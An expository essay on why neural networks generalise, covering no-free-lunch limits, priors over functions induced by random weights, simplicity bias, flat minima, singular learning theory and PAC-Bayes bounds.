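All these examples have finitely many functions, so equal weight is at least well defined. Suppose instead that the output can be any whole number, such as the number of birds that will visit a garden tomorrow. There are then infinitely many functions, even with a single input. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but if each has the same positive probability, enough of them will add up to more than 1, and if each has probability zero, the total is 0. Course notes from the University of Pittsburgh trace the problem to countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate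 possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities.

De Finetti rejected this rule because it forbids a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Without the rule, every ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, we can't assume in that case that relabelling the tickets leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can relabel the tickets so that the even numbers become the multiples of four and the odd numbers become all the rest. If relabelling made no difference, the evens and the odds would each have probability 1/2, and so would the multiples of four. The same reasoning gives probability 1/2 to each of the three groups of numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 3 when divided by four. Together with the multiples of four, these groups cover all the tickets without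 overlapping, yet the four probabilities add up to 2.

Giving up the rule also has odd effects on learning. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, discusses a paradox that Lester Dubins discovered. In a standard version, a fair coin determines whether a number comes from de Finetti's lottery or from an ordinary distribution that gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. Every number has probability zero in the lottery and a positive probability in the ordinary distribution, so whichever number we see, we will be certain that it came from the ordinary distribution. We know this before looking, when the probability that it came from the ordinary distribution is still only 1/2.

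Functions with real-number outputs raise another problem. Moving a shape does not change its volume, and we can move a set of functions by adding the same function to every member. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke give a short proof in *Prevalence* that the usual infinite-dimensional spaces of functions have no useful measure that such a move leaves unchanged.

We can illustrate the proof with the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, where the distance between two functions is the largest vertical gap between their graphs. The functions within distance 1 of the zero function form a ball of radius 1. This ball contains an infinite list of functions that are each zero except for one narrow bump of height 0.6, with no two bumps overlapping. Any two of these functions are 0.6 apart, so balls of radius 1/4 around them don't overlap. These small balls all lie inside the large one, and they must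 all have the same size because we can shift any of them onto any other.

If the large ball has finite size, each small ball must have size zero, because infinitely many equal positive sizes would add up to infinity. But a countable list of these small balls covers the whole space, so the whole space would also have size zero. The same argument works for balls of any radius, so the only other possibility is that every ball has infinite size. The argument fails in the plane, because a disc of radius 1 has room for at most 16 separate discs of radius 1/4.

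Hunt and colleagues offer a replacement for "almost every" that does not rely on a single measure. By their definition, almost every continuous function on the interval is too jagged to have a slope at any point. But the definition only identifies sets that contain almost none or almost all of the functions. We can't use it to say, for example, that 30% of functions have some property, so it does not provide a prior.

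A uniform measure can still exist when there are infinitely many inputs. If the outputs come from a finite list, or from a range with fixed limits, we can draw each output independently and uniformly. With two outputs and one input for each whole number, this extends the equal weighting of finite coin-toss sequences to infinite ones. Knowing some outputs still doesn't help predict the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Gerhard Schurz's observation that, under this measure, the probability is 1 that no program can compute the sequence of outputs. A learner who adopts the measure in order to be neutral is therefore making a very strong assumption, because they are certain in advance that no program could generate the outputs.

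### Counting only the functions a network can represent

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, an influential paper by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), gave strong reasons to doubt that counting only the functions a network can compute would solve the problem. This restriction might have helped, since restricting the count to polynomials eventually made learning possible in the 19-number example.

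They proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any outputs on *n* different inputs, where each input is a list of *d* numbers. The network first combines each input into a single number, using *d* weights chosen so that no two inputs get the same number. We order the inputs by these numbers. The rest of the network adds up *n* functions, each of which is zero up to a threshold and then follows a straight line. Each input's number has one threshold just below it. The slope of the first line sets the output for the first input. The second function is zero at the first input, so its slope can set the second output without changing the first, and so on.

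A network of this design with 122,352 weights can represent every possible labelling of 60,000 photographs of 2,352 numbers each. Many ordinary image classifiers have far more weights. Counting only the functions the network can represent therefore rules out no labellings, and a labelling drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data still has an expected test accuracy of 10%.

A network might be able to represent a function that training would never find. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones. They kept the same training settings and turned off the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting.

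| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although the labels contained no pattern to learn. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels.

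Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that if training could reach only an inflexible family of functions, it would have failed to fit the random labels. This undermines the hope, reasonable before the experiment, that training could reach only a small part of what a network can represent. Such a limit would have helped explain generalisation, because classical learning theory guarantees that if a family of functions has limited flexibility, performance on enough training data will be close to performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the results do not contradict this theory. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires limited flexibility, but a learner can still do well without a guarantee if its bias suits the data.

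Giving equal weight to every function a network can represent also suggests that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. But Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalise better, and never do worse if engineers adjust the training settings to suit the width.

The count depends on which inputs we include. If we count each function on all possible images once, a labelling of the 60,000 photographs counts once for every way the network can extend it to other images. The number of extensions can vary between labellings because no network of fixed size can represent every function on all images. A labelling that needs only some of the network's parameters may leave the rest free to produce many extensions, and would then count many times. Equal weight on the network's functions therefore doesn't have to mean equal weight on labellings,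 although this count would be very hard to do for a realistic network.

Training can also find functions that fit the true labels but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that showed this by rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of "poison" examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments. In one, two networks with the same design and starting weights were trained on photographs of house numbers, and both got every training image right. The ordinarily trained network reached 97.1% accuracy on the test images, while the poisoned one reached only 28.2%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. In a simpler problem with two classes, the researchers found bad solutions close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training.

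The researchers needed extra examples to steer the networks towards these bad solutions, so the experiments don't show that such solutions are common. Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training misses the bad solutions because they take up much less volume in the space of weights. In high dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. For one of their networks, which had 269,722 weights, a region 10% wider in every direction has about 10^11,164 times the volume.

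*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports similar experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The regions around poisoned solutions were typically smaller than those around ordinary ones, and the difference was noticeable even when the poisoned examples amounted to about 3% of the original training set.

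## What distribution over functions do random network weights produce?

A neural network with a single unit is small enough that we can list its weight settings by hand. Take the inputs *a* and *b* from the two-input table, and let the unit output 1 if

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃

is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of the three weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
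|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| AND, OR and nine others | 1 each |
| The remaining three | 0 |

"Always 0" is common because many settings keep the sum at or below zero. If *w*₃ is −1, eight of the nine choices for the other two weights give "always 0", and the ninth, with both set to 1, gives AND. If *w*₃ is 0, the four choices in which neither of the other weights is positive also give "always 0". In total, 12 settings give "always 0" and one gives AND.

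Suppose all 27 settings are equally likely, and the data are the same three zeros as before. Thirteen settings fit the data, and twelve of them give 0 on the missing row, so the fourth output is 0 with probability 12/13, compared with 1/2 when all functions were equally likely.

The values −1, 0 and 1 were an arbitrary choice, and the probability of "always 0" depends on them. If we allow only −1 and 1, three of the eight settings give "always 0" and one gives AND, so the probability falls to 3/4. If we draw all three weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.95. "Always 0" is more likely than AND under all three choices.

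### Sampling a larger network

In their 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with too many weight settings to list. It had seven binary inputs, one binary output, and two hidden layers of 40 units each between them. The hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. They drew the weights between 10 million and 10 billion times, from several normal and uniform distributions, and recorded the resulting function each time. They also checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions.

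If these functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice in ten billion draws would be about 1 in 10^19. In fact some came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function with rank *r* was close to

1 / (88.7 × *r*),

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This formula is a version of Zipf's law, which is best known for describing how often different words occur in a text. It has no adjustable numbers, and it gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports the same pattern for other architectures and datasets.

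Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, a figure they get by extending the formula to the last rank. Ten billion draws cannot measure a probability far below one in ten billion, so the experiment covers only about eight of those 39 orders of magnitude. The evidence that some functions are vastly more likely than others is strong, but the probabilities of the rarest functions are extrapolated.

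### Measuring simplicity

The common functions were simple by several measures. The main one comes from file compression. The researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, listing the inputs in numerical order. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads such a string from left to right and starts a new piece at each pattern that hasn't appeared before, so a repetitive string is cut into few pieces. The complexity score is the average number of pieces from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by 7 (log₂ 128), except that constant strings get a score of 7.

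In 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had a low complexity score. More probable functions also tended to be simpler when the researchers counted the operations in a short logical expression for the function, or measured how often changing an input bit changes the output. Entropy is a cruder measure that depends only on the balance of 0s and 1s, so it rates the string 101010… as maximally complex even though the pattern is obvious.

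These measures are stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which no algorithm can compute in general. There is a theoretical reason to expect it to be related to probability. Someone who knows a network's design and the distribution of its weights could, in principle, work out the probability of every function and assign short codes to the common ones. A function with probability *P* would need a code of about log₂(1/*P*) binary digits. That code and a description of the network's design together specify the function completely. The function's complexity *K* therefore can't be much greater than log₂(1/*P*) plus the length of the design's description, which is short because it doesn't include any particular weights. Rearranging this gives an upper limit on the probability. The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use is

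P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K* is now one of the computable stand-ins. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function.

The practical version applies under several conditions. The parameter-function map must be nonlinear and much simpler than a typical function it produces. There must be many possible functions, and many more weight settings than functions. The map's outputs also must not be mainly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which have high complexity when measured with a compression algorithm.

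The bound implies that complex functions are improbable, but not that simple functions are probable. Even a uniform distribution over all functions satisfies the ideal version, because each function has probability 2^−128 and can be described in about 128 binary digits by writing out its table. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that one exists. The evidence that networks have such a bias comes from sampling and from theorems about particular kinds of network.

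### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, we can calculate the induced prior without sampling any weights. A network's output is the sum of contributions from all the units in its last hidden layer. If the layer is wide and the weights are independent, these contributions are many small random terms, so the output for each input follows a bell curve by the central limit theorem. The outputs for different inputs are correlated because the same weights produce all of them.

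As the width of the layers goes to infinity, with the variance of the weights shrinking in proportion, the outputs *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) for any list of *n* inputs have a joint density proportional to

exp(−½ *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*).

Here *K* is a table of covariances, not a complexity. Its entry for two inputs is the product of the network's outputs for them, averaged over random weights. If the outputs for every finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, the distribution over functions is a Gaussian process. *K* depends only on the number of layers, the type of unit, and the spread of the weights, so these determine the whole prior.

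Suppose a network has one very wide hidden layer of ReLUs and no constant terms like *w*₃. For two inputs of equal length at an angle φ to each other, the correlation between the outputs is

(sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π.

At 60 degrees the correlation is about 0.61. If we label positive outputs 1 and negative outputs 0, the two inputs get the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.61)/π, or about 0.71. If all functions had equal weight, this probability would be 1/2. Under the Gaussian process, known labels therefore help predict unknown ones, especially for similar inputs.

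Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the formula with a network that had two hidden layers of 784 ReLUs. They drew its weights 10 million times and recorded the labels it gave to ten images of handwritten digits. The frequencies of the labellings agreed closely with those of the Gaussian process. They also studied a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. They drew 250 weight settings, recorded how each network labelled 1,000 photographs, and used the Gaussian process approximation to estimate the probability of each labelling. The probable labellings were again the simple ones.

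### A theorem about flipping bits

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019), De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd used the Gaussian-process approximation to prove that wide random ReLU networks favour one kind of simplicity. They considered networks that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes, and asked how many bits must be flipped to change a string's class.

For a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, the answer is very few. Each string has *n* neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and each neighbour has a 1/2 chance of being in the other class, so for long strings there is almost certain to be one. If we flip randomly chosen bits one after another, it takes two flips on average to change the class. For a random network, De Palma and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest string in the other class is at least about

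√(*n* / (2π ln *n*)),

and that the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to *n*. In their simulations this number was about *n*/3. With 10,000 bits, the nearest string in the other class is therefore at least 13 flips away on average, and it takes about 3,300 random flips to change the class.

A rough calculation shows where the proportion comes from. Flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount whose variance is at most about 4/*n* times the output's variance. If successive changes were independent, their combined variance would reach the output's variance after about *n*/4 flips, and the output would become likely to change sign only then.

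A function with a short description isn't always simple in this sense. A very short program can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. But flipping any single input bit changes the output, so the theorem implies that the probability of a random network computing parity is exponentially small in *n*.

The proofs cover the limit of infinite width, but De Palma and colleagues found that simulations agreed well with them for layers of about 100 units or more. The same growth rates hold for other types of unit, but their constants can become exponentially small as layers are added. A deep network of such units could therefore be very sensitive to changes in its input.

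### Which networks have the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested how the bias depends on a network's components. They drew random weights from uniform distributions and evaluated each network on a grid of points in a square to get a greyscale picture of its function. They measured each picture's Lempel-Ziv complexity and how well low-frequency waves or low-order polynomials could approximate it. The three measures agreed closely.

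Almost all the ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth or weight size. Complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws are unlikely to produce. In networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The number of units in a layer made no difference. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, pushed all the networks towards simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size.

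Another network was not biased toward slow waves over fast ones. Its weights directly set the strength of each wave in the picture, so random weights produced something like the static on an old television. It could be trained in the ordinary way, but it was practically useless. A network can therefore have many weights and layers, and be trainable, without having a useful prior.

Language models appear to get their bias from the same components. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each copy had new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive on average. They became more complex when the researchers replaced the model's usual units with tanh or sine units, and less complex with ReLUs.

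A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple. In another experiment, networks had to add up some whole numbers and classify the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more rapidly the correct label alternates. ReLU networks fitted the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other types of unit generalised in all three after the researchers tuned them to favour more complex functions.

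Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in a ten-layer tanh network with the same seven binary inputs. They drew its weights 100 million times from each of several normal distributions, with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. The bias grew weaker as the initial weights grew larger, because large weights magnify small differences between inputs from layer to layer, until similar inputs get almost unrelated outputs. Researchers call this the chaotic regime. The size of the weights made little difference in a ReLU network because, apart from the effect of constant terms, doubling every weight in a layer only doubles the outputs, which doesn't change their sign.

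Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Almost every draw can still give a complex function, even when the most probable single function is very simple, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. There are about 2^50 times as many functions with complexity 100 as with complexity 50. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−*K*), a random network is about as likely to have complexity 50 as 100. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), complexity 100 is about 1,000 times as likely as complexity 50.

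After training on 64 of the 128 rows, networks with large initial weights made far more errors on simple targets than networks with small ones, while both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also worsened the results of tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. According to Mingard's thesis, chaotic tanh networks of infinite depth have a uniform prior over functions, so putting the measure on weights instead of functions doesn't always avoid the no-free-lunch result.

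### Weights need a measure too

The experiments with larger weights changed only the distribution from which the weights came. It might seem that we could avoid choosing a distribution by using ordinary volume in the space of weights. A network with two weights shows why this fails. It computes

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*w*₂*x*,

a straight line through the origin with slope *w*₁*w*₂. Suppose a rough measurement has told us that the slope is between 1 and 4. Is it more likely to be between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 4?

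If we draw the weight settings as points in a plane, every range of slopes covers an infinite area, so we can't compare them by area. For example, for any positive *w*₁, the slope is between 1 and 2 if *w*₂ is between 1/*w*₁ and 2/*w*₁, an interval of length 1/*w*₁. Adding up these lengths over all positive *w*₁ gives infinity. The same happens for slopes between 2 and 4.

One remedy is to count only the settings inside a square box and then let the box grow. If both weights lie between −10 and 10, slopes from 2 to 4 take up 1.67 times as much area as slopes from 1 to 2. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000 the ratio is 1.90, and it approaches 2 as the box grows. But if we draw both weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope is between 1 and 2 about 7.4% of the time and between 2 and 4 about 2.8% of the time, so the smaller slopes are about 2.7 times as likely. If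 the standard deviation is 3 instead, the larger slopes are about 1.3 times as likely as the smaller ones.

| Measure on the two weights | Favoured slopes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary area in the whole plane | Undefined | Undefined |
| Uniform in a box, as the box grows | 2 to 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1 to 2 | About 2.7 to 1 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 2 to 4 | About 1.3 to 1 |

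The area is infinite because of a symmetry. If we multiply *w*₁ by some nonzero number and divide *w*₂ by it, the function stays the same, so every nonzero slope corresponds to a pair of curves that extend to infinity. ReLU networks have the same symmetry. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α multiplies that layer's outputs by α, and dividing the weights out of the layer by α cancels the change.

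*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to criticise a popular explanation of generalisation, which holds that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. A minimum is a weight setting where no nearby setting has a lower training error, and it is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Rescaling can make a minimum sharper without changing the function. In the two-weight network, suppose the correct slope is 1, and measure the error by (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the correct slope, but in the steepest direction the error curves upwards about 50 times as sharply at the second setting.

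Dinh and colleagues also prove that we can't rank the minima of a ReLU network with one hidden layer by volume. Around any minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, the connected region in which the error stays within a given tolerance has infinite volume. Rescaling a small block of weight settings in this region multiplies the block's volume by α^(*n*₁ − *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, we can make the volume as large as we like. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but we can create infinitely many separate copies of the block.

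*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) developed a measure of flatness designed to account for such rescalings, including those of a single unit's weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still described the general problem as unsolved.

This criticism is less serious for the induced prior than for measures of flatness at a single setting. No region can have infinite size under a probability distribution, and a function's prior is the total probability of all the settings that compute it, flat or sharp. But Dinh and colleagues also point out that a change of variables can make the same minimum flat or sharp. As in the earlier example of *w* = *u*³, such a change can also alter the induced prior, unless we convert the distribution along with the variables.

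### Using the initial distribution

One way to choose a measure is to use the distribution from which engineers actually draw a network's starting weights. This is part of the training procedure, so using it doesn't require the principle of indifference. A common choice is a uniform distribution between −*s* and *s*, where

*s* = √(6 / (number of inputs to the layer + number of outputs)).

For a layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, *s* is about 0.06. The network's design and this distribution together determine the prior over functions, even if that prior is hard to compute.

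The distribution over functions at random weights describes what an untrained network is likely to compute. The same distribution, restricted to the weights that fit the data, may not describe networks after training. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the right bell curve for the weights, for that purpose, is whichever best matches the behaviour of SGD. They found that the variance of trained weights was about a tenth of the value they had used in their calculations, though they caution that the variance after training needn't equal that of the best prior. Only experiments that compare trained networks with randomly drawn ones that fit the data can show how closely the two match.

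The prior also reflects engineers' experience, because they choose network designs and weight sizes that have worked well on real problems. It therefore already includes some knowledge of what those problems are like. That may be a good reason to trust it, but it also means the prior isn't a neutral starting point.

### Using what the distributions have in common

Another approach is to look for conclusions that hold for every reasonable distribution over the weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes this approach. If *L*(*w*) is the average error of a network with weights *w* over all the data it could meet, and *V*(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum, the theory describes how quickly *V*(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero.

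Take two error functions, with both weights between −1 and 1. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε. For *w*₁²*w*₂², the condition is that the product *w*₁*w*₂ lies between −√ε and √ε. These settings form a cross along the two axes, with area

4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

| Tolerance ε | Area for *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Area for *w*₁²*w*₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 | 42 |
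| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | About 10,000 |

Both errors have a minimum of zero, but the second is close to zero over a much larger volume of weight settings, because either weight can vary freely while the other is zero. The second is also the error of the two-weight network at *x* = 1 when the correct slope is 0.

In general, as ε approaches zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(*m* − 1).

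The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number *m* is its multiplicity. For *w*₁² + *w*₂², λ and *m* are both 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂², λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2, which accounts for the logarithm. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, where λ is 1/4, and explains λ as the number of extra binary digits needed to specify a setting when we halve an already small error. If the error rises like a bowl in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. A smaller value means the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the error.

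The exponent matters because it affects the posterior. Here *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output, and the posterior reweights settings by how well they fit. With *n* examples, the posterior weight of the region around a minimum is roughly proportional to

*e*^(−*nL*ₙ) × *n*^(−λ),

where *L*ₙ is the average error on the training data, and we ignore logarithmic factors. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. With 10,000 examples, a region with exponent 1/2 gains a factor of 100 over one with exponent 1. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as Bayesian inference preferring simpler solutions, with λ as the measure of simplicity.

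Changing the distribution over the weights usually changes the constant *c* but not λ or *m*, so some comparisons come out the same under different distributions. In the two-weight network, the error for any correct slope other than zero has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 1. Slope 0 has the same λ but *m* = 2, so under the box and all the bell curves its volume is larger by a factor that grows as the tolerance shrinks. The box and the bell curves give different results when slopes from 1 to 2 are compared with slopes from 2 to 4. The theory can't settle that comparison, because those slopes all have the same λ and *m* and differ only in their constants, which depend on the distribution.

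Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables whose inverse is also smooth, which includes Dinh's rescalings. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that rescaling did not affect numerical estimates of λ either, if they adjusted the sampling method suitably. Their estimates matched the known values in linear networks of up to 100 million weights, for which λ can be calculated exactly. They noted that nobody had yet calculated λ exactly for a deep nonlinear network.

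These results require the weights to lie in a bounded region, the error to be a sufficiently smooth function of them, and the prior density to be positive and finite at the minimum. The earlier trick of storing *u* and using *w* = *u*³ breaks the last condition, because drawing *u* uniformly gives *w* an infinite density at zero. In terms of *u*, the error *w*₁² + *w*₂² becomes *u*₁⁶ + *u*₂⁶, and λ falls from 1 to 1/3. The change of variables is smooth, but its inverse is not smooth at zero.

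The exponents also describe a limit, in which the error tolerance goes to zero or the number of examples goes to infinity. With finite data, the constants can matter more. If the prior initially gives a region with exponent 1 1,000 times the weight of an equally good region with exponent 1/2, the two weights become equal only after about a million examples.

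## When does counting weights guarantee good predictions?

Once we fix a prior over functions, we can prove that most functions that fit the data predict well, where "most" means most of the prior probability. The proof works for any prior, but the number of examples it requires depends heavily on which prior we choose.

Suppose the *n* training inputs are independent draws from some distribution, and one true function labels them without mistakes. A function's error is the probability that it gives the wrong output on a new input from the same distribution. We call a function bad if its error is above ε.

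1. A bad function gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*.
2. The bad functions have a total prior of at most 1. Averaged over all the training sets we might have drawn, the bad functions that fit therefore have a total prior of at most (1 − ε)^*n*. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the bad functions that fit our data have a total prior of at most (1 − ε)^*n*/δ.
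3. The true function always fits. If its prior is *p*, the fitting functions have a total prior of at least *p*.

Dividing the second quantity by the third gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

bad share of the posterior ≤ (1 − ε)^*n* / (δ*p*).

Suppose the prior gives the true function a probability *p* of 2^−100, which is less than one in a million trillion trillion. For at least 99% of training sets, we want functions with more than 5% error to make up at most 1% of the posterior. With *n* training examples, this is guaranteed if 0.95^*n* is at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 2^−100, so 1,531 examples are enough. Halving *p* adds only about 13.5 examples.

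| Prior of the true function | Examples required |
|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 315 |
| 2^−100 | 1,531 |
| 2^−1,000 | 13,693 |
| 2^−1,000,000 | About 13.5 million |

In the last row, all binary functions of a million possible inputs get equal weight, and the number of examples required exceeds the number of inputs. A direct calculation gives a lower figure, but still not a useful one. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit is wrong on about half the inputs outside the data, so its overall error falls to 5% only when the learner has memorised the outputs for 90% of all inputs. If every input is equally likely and repeats can occur, that takes about 2.3 million draws.

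We can also see why only the logarithm of *p* matters by imagining that we draw functions from the prior until one fits the data. The function we stop at has exactly the posterior distribution. Berchenko (2024) studied this procedure as a "naive algorithm", and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analyse it as "guess and check" in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. As Pakman and colleagues explain, the true function takes 1/*p* draws to appear on average, so the search usually stops within about that many. We could have written down this list of roughly 1/*p* candidates before seeing any data. If a list has *M* candidates, the chance that any bad one fits is at most *M*(1 − ε)^*n*, so *n* only has to grow with the logarithm of *M*.

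### Why the prior has to come first

The proof fails if someone chooses the prior after looking at the data. In the earlier example of functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with three known outputs, the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less divide into 361 families of 361, according to their *x*³ and *x*² coefficients. Whatever the three outputs are, exactly 19 of these families have a member that fits. If the outputs are random, a family named in advance has a 1 in 19 chance of containing a fit, so finding one is some evidence for that family. Finding a fit is no evidence for a family picked afterwards, because someone who has seen the outputs can always pick one that contains a fit.

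In a more blatant case, someone looks at 1,531 examples, writes down a function that gives the right output on each of them and the wrong output everywhere else, and then claims it was their only hypothesis all along. The function was certain to fit because they copied the outputs from the examples. If they had chosen a function with more than 5% error before seeing the examples, it would have fitted all of them with a probability below 10^−34.

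Researchers can legitimately use data to choose a prior. One way is to set some examples aside for the choice and leave them out of *n*. Another is to list the candidate priors in advance and average them, which divides *p* by at most the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, this adds about 135 examples to the calculation above. Real network designs are harder to judge because they are based partly on experience with the same standard image collections that researchers now use to study generalisation.

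### The PAC-Bayes bound

We can't calculate *p* without knowing the true function. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by using P(*S*), the total prior of all the functions that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version that goes back to David McAllester, which John Langford and Matthias Seeger later tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ,

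−ln(1 − *e*) ≤ (ln(1/P(*S*)) + ln(2*n*/δ)) / (*n* − 1),

where *e* is the average error of functions drawn from the posterior. If P(*S*) is 2^−100, *n* is 1,531 and δ is 1%, the average error is at most 5.2%.

Guess and check takes 1/P(*S*) draws on average, so we can think of 1/P(*S*) as the effective number of hypotheses. The learner gets roughly the same guarantee as from choosing among a predetermined list of that many functions, even if the network can represent vastly more.

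P(*S*) also measures how well the prior predicts the data. Suppose we reveal the examples one at a time and update the prior after each. P(*S*) is then the product of the probabilities we gave to the correct outputs just before seeing them. If those probabilities were typically around 0.95, P(*S*) is about 0.95^*n*, and the bound on the average error approaches 5% as *n* grows. If we weight all binary functions equally, each new output has probability 1/2, so P(*S*) is 2^−*n* and the bound never gets below 50%. A prior that has predicted the data well so far will therefore probably continue to do so, as long as new examples come from the same source.

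Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(*S*) with the Gaussian-process approximation. The resulting bounds were fairly tight and followed the real errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. To apply the bounds to trained networks, they had to assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that give zero training error, an assumption they describe as informal.

The bound is on an average, and training produces a single network. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a guarantee for one draw from the posterior. Its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if *n* is larger than

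(ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

### Small networks inside large ones

To apply these results to a neural network, we need to show that random weights give the true function a large enough prior probability. Buzaglo and colleagues do this by counting the copies of a small network, the teacher, inside a larger one, the student. Each weight is equally likely to take any of *Q* values, one of which is zero.

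Suppose the student has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, with no constant terms, and a teacher with only 10 hidden units can compute the true function. The student computes the same function if 10 of its units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. Those 990 units have no effect on the output, so their 99,000 incoming weights can take any values. Only 2,000 of the student's 101,000 weights need particular values, 1,000 going into the copied units and 1,000 leaving the hidden layer. A random setting of the weights therefore computes the true function with probability at least *Q*^−2,000.

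If *Q* is 16, this probability is 2^−8,000, and our formula requires about 108,000 examples. Treating every setting of the student's weights as a separate hypothesis would require about 5.5 million. Doubling the number of hidden units doubles the number of weights but raises our formula's requirement only to about 162,000. Any 10 of the 1,000 units could also reproduce the teacher, in any order. Counting these further copies multiplies the probability by nearly 2^100, which makes little difference to 2^−8,000.

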